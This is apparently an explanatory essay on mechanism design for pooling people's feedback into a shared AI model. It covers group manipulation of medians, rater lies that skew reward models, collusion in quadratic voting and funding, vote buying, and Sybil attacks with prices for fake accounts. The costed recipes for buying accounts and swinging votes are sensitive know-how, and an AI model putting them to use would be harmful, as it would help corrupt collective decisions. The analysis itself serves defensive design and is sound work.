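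A dictatorship also resists manipulation by groups. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) point out in *Obvious group manipulations in voting* that a coalition can change the result only if it includes the dictator, who already gets her first choice.

### Why the median resists groups

The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order. That is often unrealistic on a scale like the one from −1 to 1, since someone whose ideal is 0.3 will usually prefer 0.5 to 0.9. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has one best point and likes results less the farther they lie from it on either side. With such preferences, the median is group strategyproof, even in the strong form. To prove this, suppose the number of reporters is odd and the median of the honest reports is x.

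1. More than half of the honest reports are at x or to its left.
2. Suppose a coalition misreports and the median moves right, to y. Then fewer than half of the reports are now at x or to its left.
3. At least one member whose best point is at x or to its left must therefore have reported something to the right of x.
4. For that member, y is farther from her best point than x is, on the same side. She loses.

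The same argument, with left and right swapped, covers a move to the left, so every coalition that moves the median includes someone who is worse off as a result. People who want the median to move right already report values to its right, and exaggerating doesn't help them because the median depends only on how many reports lie on each side. People whose honest view is 0.4 can pull an average towards them by all reporting 1, but if the median is 0, the same lie doesn't move it.

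With an even number of reporters, the developer must pick one of the two middle reports by a fixed convention, such as always taking the lower. Averaging them would let people gain by lying. Suppose the middle reports are 0 and 0.2 and the next one up is 0.5, so the average is 0.1. The person who wants 0.2 can report 0.4 and move the result to 0.2.

Hervé Moulin extended the idea in 1980 to medians that include fixed ballots, which the developer casts in advance. The proof still works because a fixed ballot is equivalent to a report that never changes. Fixed ballots can also make the result harder to change. If 10,000 people report and the developer adds 999 ballots at the current setting, the result moves up only if at least 5,500 people report a higher one.

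The proof assumes that members care only about the result, so it doesn't cover people who take money to misreport.

### When protection against one liar extends to a group

Michel Le Breton and Vera Zaporozhets (2009) and Salvador Barberà, Dolors Berga and Bernardo Moreno (2010) found conditions under which every strategyproof rule is also weakly group strategyproof. One sufficient condition is that the rule has at most three possible results. Other conditions restrict the preferences people may have. Bhaskara Rao, Basile and Rao (2021), in *On the relation between Preference Reversal and Strategy-Proofness*, give a short proof for a large class of preferences that includes the single-peaked ones.

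Their argument removes the coalition's members one at a time. Suppose a coalition that includes Ann gains by moving the result from a to b. Suppose also that there is a stand-in preference that ranks a above every other result that Ann truly ranks no higher than a, and b above every other result that her false report ranks no higher than b. If Ann reports the stand-in while the others are honest, a still wins. If some other result x won, and Ann truly preferred x to a, she could gain by reporting the stand-in. If she did not prefer x, the stand-in would rank a above x, so a person who really had that preference could gain by reporting Ann's true one. A strategyproof rule allows neither. For the same reason, b still wins if Ann reports the stand-in while the others lie.

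Ann's report is now the same in both situations, so the remaining members can move the result from a to b without her. Repeating this step shrinks the group to a single member who gains by lying without help, which contradicts strategyproofness. A strategyproof rule therefore also prevents groups from gaining by misreporting whenever people's possible preferences always include such a stand-in.

Results differ for matching, where each person cares about her own partner rather than a shared result. Mandal studies stable pairings, in which no two people would both prefer each other to their partners. He proves that individual and group protection are equivalent for these pairings if the possible preferences on at least one side are varied enough. But he also gives an example in which they are not equivalent when one side can take several partners, as colleges do with students.

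### The failure in two dimensions

A shared assistant usually has more than one setting. Suppose it has two, how readily it pushes back and how formal it is, and each person wants the result as close as possible to their ideal point. The developer takes the median of each setting separately. Ann's ideal is (1, 0), Ben's is (0, 1) and Cara's is (−1, −1), so both medians are 0 and the result is (0, 0).

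No single person can gain by misreporting. Ann, for example, wants more pushback, but her report is already above the median, and formality is already where she wants it. However, if Ann and Ben both report (0.5, 0.5), that becomes the result.

| Reporter and ideal point | Distance from the honest result | Distance after Ann and Ben's deal |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Ben (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 |
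| Cara (−1, −1) | 1.41 | 2.12 |

The one-dimensional proof still holds for each setting by itself, since the higher formality leaves Ann worse off on that setting. She accepts the loss because she gains more from Ben's help on pushback, and he is in the same position with the settings reversed. The stand-in argument also fails. A stand-in for Ann would have to peak at (0.5, 0.5) and still prefer (0, 0) to (0, 1), as Ann does. Those two points are equally far from (0.5, 0.5), so no preference based on distance from the peak can meet both conditions.

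People can make the same kind of trade on yes-or-no questions. Two such questions have four possible combined results, and the condition of Barberà and colleagues allows at most three. Suppose 4,900 of 10,000 people favour each of two changes to the assistant and 5,100 oppose each. One group of 101 voters badly wants the first change and mildly opposes the second, while another group of 101 feels the reverse. If each group votes for the other's change, both changes pass by 5,001 to 4,999, and everyone in the two groups, about 2% of the voters, gains. The method of Wojtowicz and colleagues, which settles a long list of either-or questions by separate votes, looks open to such deals even though no single person can gain by lying.

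### Learning from raters who may lie

Reward models score answers on many features at once, so groups have many opportunities to trade. With 100 features, two groups could make a deal on any of 4,950 pairs of features.

Kleine Buening and colleagues study raters whose satisfaction is a weighted sum of an answer's features. In this setting, one rater who lies can spoil a model for all the others. Suppose the largest weight a rater can report is 1, and 100 raters care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.01. One more rater cares only about a feature that an inaccurate answer has in a tiny amount. That answer also scores highly on a second feature, which nobody values. If she reports a weight of 1 on the second feature, she slightly outweighs the other 100 raters together, and the method picks the inaccurate answer. She gains almost nothing, while the others lose all the satisfaction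 an accurate answer would have given them. The limit on weights doesn't protect them because their honest weights are so far below it.

A strategyproof method may deliver so little of the best achievable satisfaction because of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that a deterministic strategyproof voting rule with three or more possible outcomes must be a dictatorship. The theorem applies to training methods because any vote can be written as a rating problem, so a strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule. With 100 raters, the dictator's favourite answer may be worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else, while another answer is worth almost 1 to everybody. A dictatorial method then delivers about 1% of the achievable satisfaction, however much data it has. Choosing at random doesn't improve this worst case. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof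 random rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed options.

An algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs does better if a developer can set the features independently, so that some model behaviour exists for every combination of feature levels. It estimates each rater's weights from her comparisons, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then considers every value these medians could have within the margins and chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case score.

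When the features are independent, the best behaviour pushes a feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. Each rater in effect votes yes or no on each feature, so exaggerating a weight changes nothing. The algorithm would be strategyproof if the weights were known exactly, but an estimated weight can have the wrong sign, so a rater can still gain a little by lying. The limit on her gain shrinks as √(d/N), where d is the number of features and N is the number of comparisons she makes, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Those comparisons must also cover every behaviour that a lie might lead to, including bad ones.

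With m raters, the model falls short of the best achievable average satisfaction by an amount on the order of √(d/m) + m√(d/N). If the developer doubles the number of raters, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, so the total number of comparisons grows eightfold. The first term depends on the median approaching the average as raters join, which fails when opinion is lopsided. The assumption that features are independent is also strong, since features such as length and thoroughness tend to occur together.

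The guarantee holds against one liar at a time, but not against coalitions. Suppose Ann's weights on two features are 3 and −1, Ben's are −1 and 3, and Cara's are −3 and −3. The median weight on each feature is −1, so the algorithm sets both features to their lowest level, −1. Ann's satisfaction is 3 × (−1) + (−1) × (−1) = −2, and so is Ben's. If both of them report a weight of 3 on both features, the algorithm sets both features to 1, and Ann and Ben each get 2. Cara drops from 6 to −6, which is more than the other two gain together, so total satisfaction falls. If Cara's weights were −1 and −1, she would drop only from 2 to −2, and the same lie would raise total satisfaction.

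Reward models used in practice are even further from a guarantee that no group can gain by misreporting. They are neural networks, and most of their parameters don't represent anything a rater could want more or less of.

### Measuring what a lie is worth

Almost every usable rule gives somebody a reason to lie, so it matters how strong that reason is. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures it in honest votes. A rule's manipulation leverage is the number of extra copies of her honest ballot a voter needs to always get a result at least as good as her best lie would give. With 10,000 voters, it is 5,000 under plurality voting and 9,999 under instant runoff, which is single transferable voting with one winner. Under the Borda rule it is the number of options minus two, however many people vote, so with four options it is 2. No rule that treats voters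 alike and lets every option win can guarantee a lower figure than Borda's for electorates of every size.

Berker and colleagues extend the measure to groups by giving each member of a coalition the same number of extra copies. Some rules that look acceptable for individuals then fail completely. Copeland's rule picks the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, and one voter's leverage under it is at most n − 1. But with at least five options and any odd number of voters from 13 up, two voters can gain from a joint lie that no number of honest copies will match. In their example, the two voters rank the leading options in nearly opposite orders, so their honest copies cancel out in almost every contest. If both put a compromise option first, it beats every rival. The result assumes that both members get the same number of copies, and Berker and colleagues note that unequal numbers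 might change it.

Arribillaga and colleagues instead consider a coalition that doesn't know how anybody else will vote. Its members compare the results that are possible if they are honest with those that are possible if they lie. A lie is an obvious group manipulation if honesty could lead to a result that every member likes less than anything the lie could lead to, or if the lie could lead to a result that every member likes better than anything honesty could lead to.

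Under any rule that elects an option whenever more than half of the voters rank it first, no coalition of less than half the voters has an obvious manipulation. The other voters can elect any option by all ranking it first, so the coalition can't rule out any result. With 10,000 voters and at least three options, some coalition of 5,001 always has an obvious manipulation.

This protects less against a campaign than it seems to, because a campaign can use polls to learn how others will vote and needs far fewer than 5,000 people to swing a close decision. A rule can also score well by concentrating power. Under one rule that Arribillaga and colleagues describe, a named voter decides unless everyone else agrees on a different option. This rule withstands obvious manipulation by any coalition of up to 9,998 of the 10,000 voters. Among rules that use only first choices, the only ones that withstand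 coalitions of every size are dictatorships.

### Blocs that tell the truth

Every form of strategyproofness compares what a coalition gets by lying with what it gets by reporting honestly, but none limits how far honest reports can move the result. Under the median, a bare majority whose best point is 1 sets the result to 1 without lying, and a smaller honest bloc can still shift the result.

The definitions also take the set of reporters and their preferences as given. A campaign that recruits 500 like-minded people who would not otherwise have reported, and asks them to report honestly, violates no form of strategyproofness. Neither does a campaign that changes people's minds before they report. Under the Borda rule with four options, a voter who brings along two others with the same honest ranking does at least as well as she would with her best lie. A campaign that can recruit two honest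 supporters for each voter it already has therefore loses little when a developer makes lying useless.

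## What holds a coalition together and what breaks it

A campaign that recruits people to report something they don't believe has to keep them doing it. In one deal, Ann and Ben both report (0.5, 0.5) instead of their ideal settings, (1, 0) and (0, 1), while Cara honestly reports (−1, −1). Ann and Ben both gain, but each would gain more by breaking the deal.

### Deals that members would keep

A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In 1987 the economists B. Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed a stricter test, coalition-proof equilibrium, which also considers joint changes, but only those that would last. A set of choices passes if no coalition has a deal that benefits all its members and that they would keep. Members keep a deal if no smaller group among them can gain from a further deal that its own members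 would keep. A deal between two people therefore lasts if neither gains by breaking it alone, while a deal among three also requires that no pair has a lasting way to cheat the third.

Ann and Ben's deal puts the result at (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from each one's ideal, compared with 1 without the deal. If Ann then goes back to her honest report, the median pushback stays at 0.5 but the median formality falls to 0. The result is then (0.5, 0), which is only 0.5 from her ideal but 1.12 from Ben's, so he is worse off than with no deal. Ben has the same incentive, and if both report honestly, the result returns to (0, 0).

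No other deal between them would last either. Cara's reports are the lowest on both settings, so each median is the lower of Ann's and Ben's reports. Ann can therefore always bring formality back to 0 on her own, and Ben can do the same with pushback. Honest reporting is coalition-proof in this example, although the rule isn't group strategyproof.

Some deals last because anyone who breaks them loses money. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) describes a website that pays a customer for rating a plumber only if her rating matches another customer's. A match on "good" pays $1.54 and a match on "bad" pays $2.62. After good service, the customer thinks there is an 87% chance that the other customer was satisfied too, so she expects $1.34 from an honest rating and 34 cents from a false one. After bad service, she expects $1.60 from an honest rating and 60 cents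 from a false one. Honest rating is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it pays about $1.40 on average. But it is not coalition-proof, because if all customers agree to rate every plumber "bad", each gets $2.62 every time, and anyone who breaks the agreement gets nothing.

As a remedy, Jurca and Faltings propose comparing each rating with at least four others and paying the rater more when all but one of them match. Even a good plumber sometimes does a bad job, so honest ratings sometimes differ, and under this scheme honest raters can earn more than raters who all tell the same lie. They add that no payment scheme can work if one person controls all the accounts.

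### Charging people for the loss they cause

The best-known payment rule for group decisions is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Each person reports how much each option is worth to her, and the developer picks the option with the highest total. Each person then pays the loss her report causes everyone else, which is the total value the others would have gotten without her minus the total they get with her.

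Suppose a change to the assistant is worth $40 each to Ann and Ben and would cost Cara $100. If all three report honestly, the change doesn't happen. If Ann alone claims $110, it goes ahead, but she pays $60, the net loss to Ben and Cara, for something worth $40 to her. If Ben claims $110 as well, either claim outweighs Cara's $100 without the other, so neither report changes the decision. Ann and Ben then pay nothing, and Cara loses $100.

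This deal is fairly stable because Ann has no reason to break it. If she went back to being honest, the change would still go ahead and she would still pay nothing, though Ben would then owe $60.

The mechanism in Wagner and Meir's *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (2023) gives coalition members a reason to break their agreement. People choose a shared budget by each proposing a tax and a division of the money. The payments leave each person with everybody's total reported satisfaction minus an amount she can't affect, so she does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. In a yes-or-no decision, many different reports lead to the same result, which is why Ann could lie without losing anything. A budget shifts a little with every change in a report, so a member of any colluding plan would do better by going back to honesty. Wagner and Meir suggest that such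 coalitions are therefore unlikely to form. The result assumes that the designer knows how satisfaction rises with spending on each item, apart from the weight each person gives it.

In a large population, though, a member gains very little by leaving the coalition. Suppose 10,000 people's honest reports would average 0, each person's dissatisfaction is the square of her distance from the result, and the developer charges VCG payments. If 500 people whose honest view is 0.5 all report 1, the average moves by 0.025 and each of them gains about 0.024. A member who reported honestly instead would gain another 0.000025, about a thousandth as much. Even slight loyalty to the group would outweigh that. Wagner and Meir prove that under some further assumptions the payments become negligible as the population grows. Smaller payments make the mechanism easier to use for a town's budget, but they also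 reduce the penalty for lying.

### Sharing votes that cost v²

In quadratic voting, a person can buy several votes on one question, and v votes cost v². Each extra vote costs more than the last, which acts as a soft cap on influence. The tenth vote alone costs 19, so only someone who cares a lot will buy it. If each extra vote is worth w to a voter, she buys about w/2 votes, so the number she buys is proportional to how strongly she feels.

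People can avoid the rising price by splitting the votes among themselves. If k people each buy v/k votes, they pay k × (v/k)² = v²/k in total. One person pays 10,000 for a hundred votes, while ten people pay 1,000 between them and a hundred people pay 100. The total is the same whether the hundred buyers are friends or fake accounts.

Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, look for deals that lower the cost for at least one member without raising it for any other or changing any option's total. In one example, five voters cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on the same option, with negative numbers for votes against. The total is 3 and the cost is 157. They could instead cast 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 votes, which gives the same total at a cost of 5.

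Voters can also swap votes. Suppose Ann casts 6 votes for proposal X and 2 for proposal Y, while Ben does the opposite, so each pays 40. If both instead cast 4 votes for each proposal, each proposal still gets 8 votes and each voter pays 32. But Ann's original votes imply that she values a vote for X at 12 and a vote for Y at 4. If Ben keeps the deal and she goes back to 6 and 2, X gains two votes and Y loses two. That change is worth 16 to her and costs her 8 more, so she gains 8 by breaking the deal. The table shows what each person gains compared with honest voting.

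| | Ben keeps the deal | Ben breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps the deal | Ann 8, Ben 8 | Ann −8, Ben 16 |
| Ann breaks it | Ann 16, Ben −8 | 0 each |

Ann and Ben each gain 8 more by breaking the deal, whatever the other does, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Georgescu and colleagues expect opportunities for such swaps in almost every real election, because voters rarely care about the same issues equally. Their main defence is complete ballot secrecy, which prevents voters from proving that they kept their side of a deal.

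Repeated dealings make these swaps easier to sustain. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies Optimism, a blockchain project whose selected voters reward useful software. In its first round, the support a voter gave a project was the square root of the tokens she assigned to it. A voter who assigns 100 tokens to her favourite project gives it 10 units of support. If two voters with different favourites each split 100 tokens evenly between the two projects, each project gets √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1 units, which is √2 times as much. With k voters and k projects, each project gets √k times as much.

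If one voter of the pair cheats, her project gets 17.1 units and her partner's gets 7.1, so cheating benefits her in a single round. Voters who expect to meet again have more reason to cooperate, so Yu and colleagues recommend changing the voters often. They also simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects, and found that a colluding pair hardly changed the overall division of funds. Two voters in 133 would be expected to have little effect, so the result is weak evidence about larger groups.

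According to Georgescu and colleagues, Glen Weyl showed in 2017 that a coalition must be large to spoil the efficiency of quadratic voting. They suggest the square root of the population as a guide to the size needed, and they doubt that groups that large can coordinate. In California this is about 6,000 people, which is large for a secret conspiracy but not for an online campaign.

### Splitting a gift under quadratic funding

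Quadratic funding applies the same idea to gifts. In Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, a project that receives gifts c₁, c₂ and so on ends up with

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²,

and a sponsor pays the difference between F and the gifts. The rule is meant to solve the problem that donors give too little to things everybody shares, since each counts only her own benefit. Let S be the sum of the square roots. An extra dollar from a donor who has given c raises the project's funding by S/√c dollars, so she keeps giving until her own benefit from a dollar of funding falls to √c/S. Across all donors these fractions add up to 1. Giving therefore stops when the last dollar of funding brings the donors a dollar of benefit between them, which is the efficient point.

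If k people split a gift of c equally, the project gets (k × √(c/k))² = kc. A $100 gift yields $100 under one name but $10,000 under 100 names, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. Here too, the result is the same whether the names belong to 100 friends or to one person with 100 accounts.

*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) shows that the sponsor's payment grows with the number of pairs of contributors. The payment is highest when all contributors divide their money in the same way. If 50 people give a dollar each to one project and 50 others give a dollar each to another, each project gets $2,500. If all 100 people instead give 50 cents to each project, each gets $5,000, so the two camps double their funding without spending more.

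Pasquini looked for mutual support of this kind in two late-2020 funding rounds on Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software. When members of a project's team gave to other projects, at least 20% of those gifts were reciprocated. This is consistent with deals between teams, but teams that like each other's work would produce the same pattern.

To limit the cost, Buterin and colleagues propose that the sponsor fund only a fraction α of the full match, so the project gets α(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)² + (1 − α)(c₁ + c₂ + …). With α = 0.1, a person who gives their own project x dollars under each of 20 names pays 20x and gets back 40x from the first term. They put the break-even point at 1/α, or 10 names. But their example leaves out the second term, which brings the total to 58x. With both terms, a person profits with even two names, paying 2x and getting back 2.2x.

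They also consider a cartel of 100 people who each give $1,000 and share the proceeds equally. Again counting only the first term, the project gets $1,000,000, so each member gets $10,000, a profit of $9,000. If one member secretly gives nothing, the project gets $980,100. Her share falls by $199, but she saves $1,000, so she is $801 better off. Every other member faces the same choice, so the cartel tends to fall apart.

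A cartel member who withholds her $1,000 gift deprives the group of $19,900, but nearly all of that loss falls on the 99 other members. One person with 100 accounts would bear the whole loss and has nobody to cheat, so fake accounts are a more stable form of collusion than a cartel of friends. An organizer can hold a cartel together by reimbursing each member only after seeing proof of her gift.

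Buterin and colleagues recommend identity checks, a modest α, audits of small groups that receive large matches, and penalties much larger than the amount stolen. Later versions of quadratic funding also pay less for gifts from contributors who appear to be linked.

### What a vote buyer needs to see

The same need for proof applies to bribery. In 2026 Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, in *B-Privacy*, modelled a buyer who offers voters money and decides whom to pay from whatever the organizers publish. Suppose a voter would lose U if the buyer's side won, and her vote has a probability Δ of deciding the result. Let α now stand for how much more likely she is to get the money if she votes as told. A bribe b persuades her if

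αb ≥ ΔU.

Among 10,000 independent, evenly split voters, Δ is about 0.8%. A voter who would lose $50 if the buyer's side won therefore loses only 40 cents on average by switching her vote. If the buyer can see her ballot, α is 1 and a 40-cent bribe is enough. If the buyer learns only which side won, the best option is to pay her when the buyer's side wins. Her vote raises the probability of that outcome by only 0.8 percentage points, so α equals Δ and secrecy raises the necessary bribe to $50.

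To prevent vote buying, ballot secrecy has to hold even when the voter wants to break it. In a receipt-free system, voters can't prove afterwards how they voted. Some designs achieve this by letting a voter secretly replace the key that signs her ballots. If she shows a buyer an encrypted ballot, the buyer can't tell whether it is void because she had already replaced the key. But the operator who decrypts the ballots still sees them all, and a voter can still sell the key itself inside tamper-proof hardware. Chatbot ratings are far from receipt-free, since a user can record her screen as she clicks.

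Publishing exact totals can also reveal votes when people have unequal weights. If Alice has 1.2 votes and everyone else has 1, a result of 1,507 to 2,510.2 shows which side she chose. Breckenridge and colleagues tested this on 3,844 proposals from 31 decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online groups whose members vote in proportion to their digital tokens. The votes were public, so they could check how many an observer would have been able to work out from the totals and the voters' weights alone. The observer could have identified at least one person's choice on 81.0% of the proposals, and everyone's on 29.2%.

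One method uses the fact that a voter whose weight exceeds an option's total can't have chosen that option. Another searches for the only combination of weights that adds up to the published total. It worked best in small groups, recovering every vote on about 90% of the proposals with up to 45 voters.

Vote buying is already a business in these organizations. Breckenridge and colleagues cite a market worth more than $250 million around one of them, Curve. At another, Arbitrum, the vote-buying service LobbyFi controls 8–14% of the votes on major proposals.

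One proposed defence adds random noise to the published totals but always announces the true winner. Across 2,503 proposals, this made bribery cost about 3.5 times as much on average. That figure comes from a model rather than observed bribes, and it covers only yes-or-no votes in which nobody can prove how they voted. In a large vote where each person has one vote, totals reveal much less about individual votes. But a developer who gives people's votes different weights, for example to discount accounts that look linked, could create the same leak by publishing exact totals.

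### Groups whose members have nothing to gain by leaving

Cheating and secret ballots weaken a coalition only if its members are doing something they wouldn't do by themselves, and members of a sincere group aren't. If 100 people each give a dollar to a project because they like it, the project gets $10,000 under quadratic funding without any deal or monitoring. If 100 people who each care a little buy one vote each under quadratic voting, they pay 100 in total for what would cost one person 10,000. The rules are meant to reward broad support, although they assume that each person acts alone. Buterin and colleagues acknowledge that quadratic funding is meant to help communities form but works as intended only if their members don't already cooperate closely.

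A sincere group can still fail because taking part is a nuisance. Suppose the job applicants' résumé tag needs 400 people to work. If 500 add it, any one of them can stop without affecting the result, but if more than 100 stop, the effort fails. With exactly 400, everyone is needed, so each has a reason to stay. People who contribute through ordinary use, as ChatGPT users do with their clicks, don't have this problem because taking part is no extra work.

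## One person with many accounts

When a cap applies to accounts, the easiest way around it is often a Sybil attack, in which one person uses many accounts. Distrust and secret ballots can't break up a coalition of 500 accounts that all belong to the same person.

### Why strangers can't prove they are different people

The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which considers networks that store copies of a file on several strangers' machines so that no single failure destroys it. The copies offer no protection if one machine is posing as all of them.

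A computer on a peer-to-peer network knows the others only through their messages. To find out whether two names belong to different machines, it can ask a trusted agency, run its own tests, or accept names that other machines vouch for. Douceur showed that tests and vouching both fail without a trusted agency.

A test of whether two names belong to separate machines must require something one machine couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one usually takes. But the weakest honest machine must be able to solve its own puzzle, so an attacker with 500 times that machine's resources can pass as 500 machines. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources for each new name, and the number of names has no limit. Requiring existing names to vouch for new ones only adds a step. If a new name needs five vouchers, for example, an attacker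 who gets five names accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

Tests and vouching would work if all participants had nearly equal resources and took their tests at the same time, and if there were fewer attackers than the number of vouchers a name needs. Douceur thought these conditions were unrealistic for any large system.

The developer of a shared model is in a better position because it can rely on someone else's records of who exists, such as phone numbers, which phone companies control. But a service that checks the number only at sign-up has the timing problem again, because a SIM card that has verified one account can later verify another. *Identity Amortization* (2026) cites measurements in which 58% of abusive accounts shared a phone number with at least four other accounts.

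### What an account costs

Sellers openly offer phone verifications. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of the daily price of a text-message verification on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge, which launched the index, says the supply comes from SIM farms that mass-produce fake accounts.

The average price of verifying an account in the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index is 8 US cents for Facebook, 10 for X and Instagram, 11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, and 12 for Amazon, according to Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* WhatsApp and Telegram cost more because other users can see the phone number there. An undated description from the index puts the typical price at around 50 cents, so a calculation based on 10 cents could be several times too low. It could also be too high, since *Identity Amortization* uses older prices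 of 14 to 42 cents per SIM card, which is 3 to 8 cents per account if each card verifies five.

Disposable phone numbers let people receive a verification code without using their own phone, and demand for them seems to have grown quickly. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) reports that messages to such numbers for creating fake accounts rose from thousands a year, when last measured in 2018, to millions.

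Suppose an account on the shared assistant costs 10 cents. One person can then form a coalition of size k by buying accounts. The table shows how many extra accounts she needs if they all report the same way and every honest reporter has one account.

| What she wants | 10,000 honest reporters | 1,000,000 honest reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Win an evenly split vote 84% of the time, if the others vote independently | 100 accounts, $10 | 1,000 accounts, $100 |
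| The same, if the others' opinions swing together | 1,000 accounts, $100 | 100,000 accounts, $10,000 |
| Move the average from 0 to 0.1 | 1,112 accounts, $111 | 111,112 accounts, $11,111 |
| Put the median anywhere on the scale | 10,001 accounts, $1,000 | 1,000,001 accounts, $100,000 |

Because one person can open many accounts, a cap on each account sets a price for influence but doesn't limit it. Differential privacy certificates have the same weakness. At ε = 0.1, the strongest certificate in the table from Xie and colleagues no longer held at 23 hostile users, and 23 accounts would cost $2.30.

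These prices exclude the work of running the accounts, which depends on the kind of feedback the developer collects. The index's description cites a 2022/23 estimate that €10 could buy 10,000 likes or 200 comments, so a comment cost fifty times as much as a like. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is closer to a like, while written criteria, such as those in CoVal, are closer to comments. Language models have probably made such text much cheaper to fake since then.

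A developer could make fake accounts more expensive by ignoring new accounts, but this would also shut out honest newcomers. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) analysed 38,000 accounts advertised for sale and found a median price of $298 for Instagram and $755 for TikTok. About 30% of the accounts dated from before 2020, and their age helps them escape detection. Buyers are probably paying partly for followers, which a fake voter doesn't need, so an old account without followers may cost much less.

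Removing fake accounts also raises the price, but not by much at recent removal rates. Platforms had acted against only 19.7% of the fraudulent accounts that the same researchers identified. Someone who expects to lose a fifth of her accounts can make up for it by buying a quarter more.

### Rules under which extra accounts gain nothing

A developer could instead choose a false-name-proof rule, one where nobody can gain by taking part under more than one identity.

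Strategyproof rules often still reward a person for opening extra accounts. Suppose one person prefers A and two prefer B. Under majority rule the first person can't gain by lying, but with two more accounts she wins by 3 to 2. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, point out that drawing one voter at random and adopting that voter's choice has the same weakness, because a person with more accounts is more likely to be drawn.

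Under one rule for two options, a person gains nothing by voting from extra accounts. If all votes are for the same option, it wins, and otherwise the developer tosses a coin. One vote for A is enough to prevent a unanimous result for B, and further votes for A can't cancel even one vote for B. But the rule is nearly useless, because a result of 9,999 to 1 leads to a coin toss.

No rule of this kind does much better. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) considered rules that may use chance, treat all options alike and never leave anyone worse off for having voted. He proved that all the false-name-proof ones have the same form. With some fixed probability, the developer ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise the developer draws two options at random and applies the unanimity rule to that pair. With 10,000 voters, people will probably disagree about every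 pair, so every option will have the same chance of winning.

Conitzer's theorem assumes that one person's accounts may cast different ballots. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, studied the weaker requirement that a rule withstand identical copies of one ballot. They found that no deterministic rule can meet it if people may rank the options in any order, voting never hurts the voter (a property called participation), and the rule treats all options alike.

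1. Suppose Ann votes, and then another account casts the same ballot. If the account is hers, false-name-proofness means she can't prefer the new result to the old one. If it belongs to a stranger with the same ranking, participation means that he can't prefer the old result to the new one. The rule gives the same result in both cases, since it sees only the ballots and the accounts. Ann and the stranger rank the options identically and without ties, so the old and new results must be the same.
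2. Extra copies therefore never matter, and neither does who casts a ballot. If the stranger replaces Ann, his arrival adds a copy and her departure removes one, so the result stays the same. Only the set of different rankings counts.
3. Suppose Ann ranks the options A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; Cara ranks them C, A, B; and A wins. Now rename A as B, B as C, and C as A. A rule that treats options alike must pick B. But the renaming turns Ann's ranking into Ben's, Ben's into Cara's and Cara's into Ann's, so the set of rankings is unchanged and A must still win. The same contradiction arises if B or C wins at the start.

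The argument works for any other number of options, with one voter per option. Step 2 is the hardest for a developer to accept, because it requires 9,999 people against one to give the same result as one against one.

A developer has more rules to choose from if the rule doesn't have to treat all options alike. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a 2024 result by Fioravanti and Massó on sets of yes-or-no proposals, for people who judge each proposal separately. If any combination of proposals can win, the only rules that are both strategyproof and false-name-proof adopt a proposal either when at least one person supports it or only when everyone does. Extra accounts are useless under these rules because one account can already force a change or block it, which is the opposite of an influence cap.

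Another rule in the paper counts each different ballot once, however many people cast it, and adopts a proposal if more than half of the different ballots include it. Submitting copies of a ballot therefore gains nothing, but 20 proposals allow more than a million different ballots, so someone with 1,000 accounts can submit 1,000 different ones that all include the proposal she wants. Bonifacio and Fioravanti have in mind a voter who keeps refreshing a web page and selecting the same option, but a short program could easily vary the ballots. The rule also disadvantages honest groups, since 5,000 people who agree on every proposal count as one.

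### When each extra account costs something

The impossibility results assume that accounts are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, gave each voter one free vote and charged c for every further one, where c is a fraction of what winning is worth to her. For two options that both have some support, the best false-name-proof rule lets the leading option win with probability

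1/2 + c × (its lead in votes),

up to a maximum of 1. One more vote raises her side's chance by at most c, which is what it costs her, so buying it never pays.

In a large electorate, this rule gives nearly the same results as majority rule because narrow leads are rare. With c = 0.01, a lead of 50 votes guarantees a win. If voters choose independently and are equally likely to pick either option, the option with fewer votes wins about 10% of the time with 10,000 voters and about 1% of the time with a million.

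The value of c, the cost of an account as a fraction of what winning is worth, depends on the stakes. If an account costs 10 cents, c is 1% for a person who values winning at $10 and one hundred-millionth for a company that values it at $10 million. A rule that deters the company must use the smaller c, and a 6,000 to 4,000 vote then gives the leader only a 50.002% chance of winning. An account price that deters ordinary users therefore does almost nothing to deter whoever has the most to gain, unless the developer also gives votes almost no influence on the result.

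Groups make this worse because their members can share the cost. Suppose c is 0.15 and the vote is tied at 2 to 2. If each of A's supporters buys one extra vote, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%. Each of them pays 0.15 and gains 0.30. To deter such deals, Wagman and Conitzer let each further vote add only c divided by the number of votes that side already has. The leader's chance is then roughly

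1/2 + c × ln(a/b),

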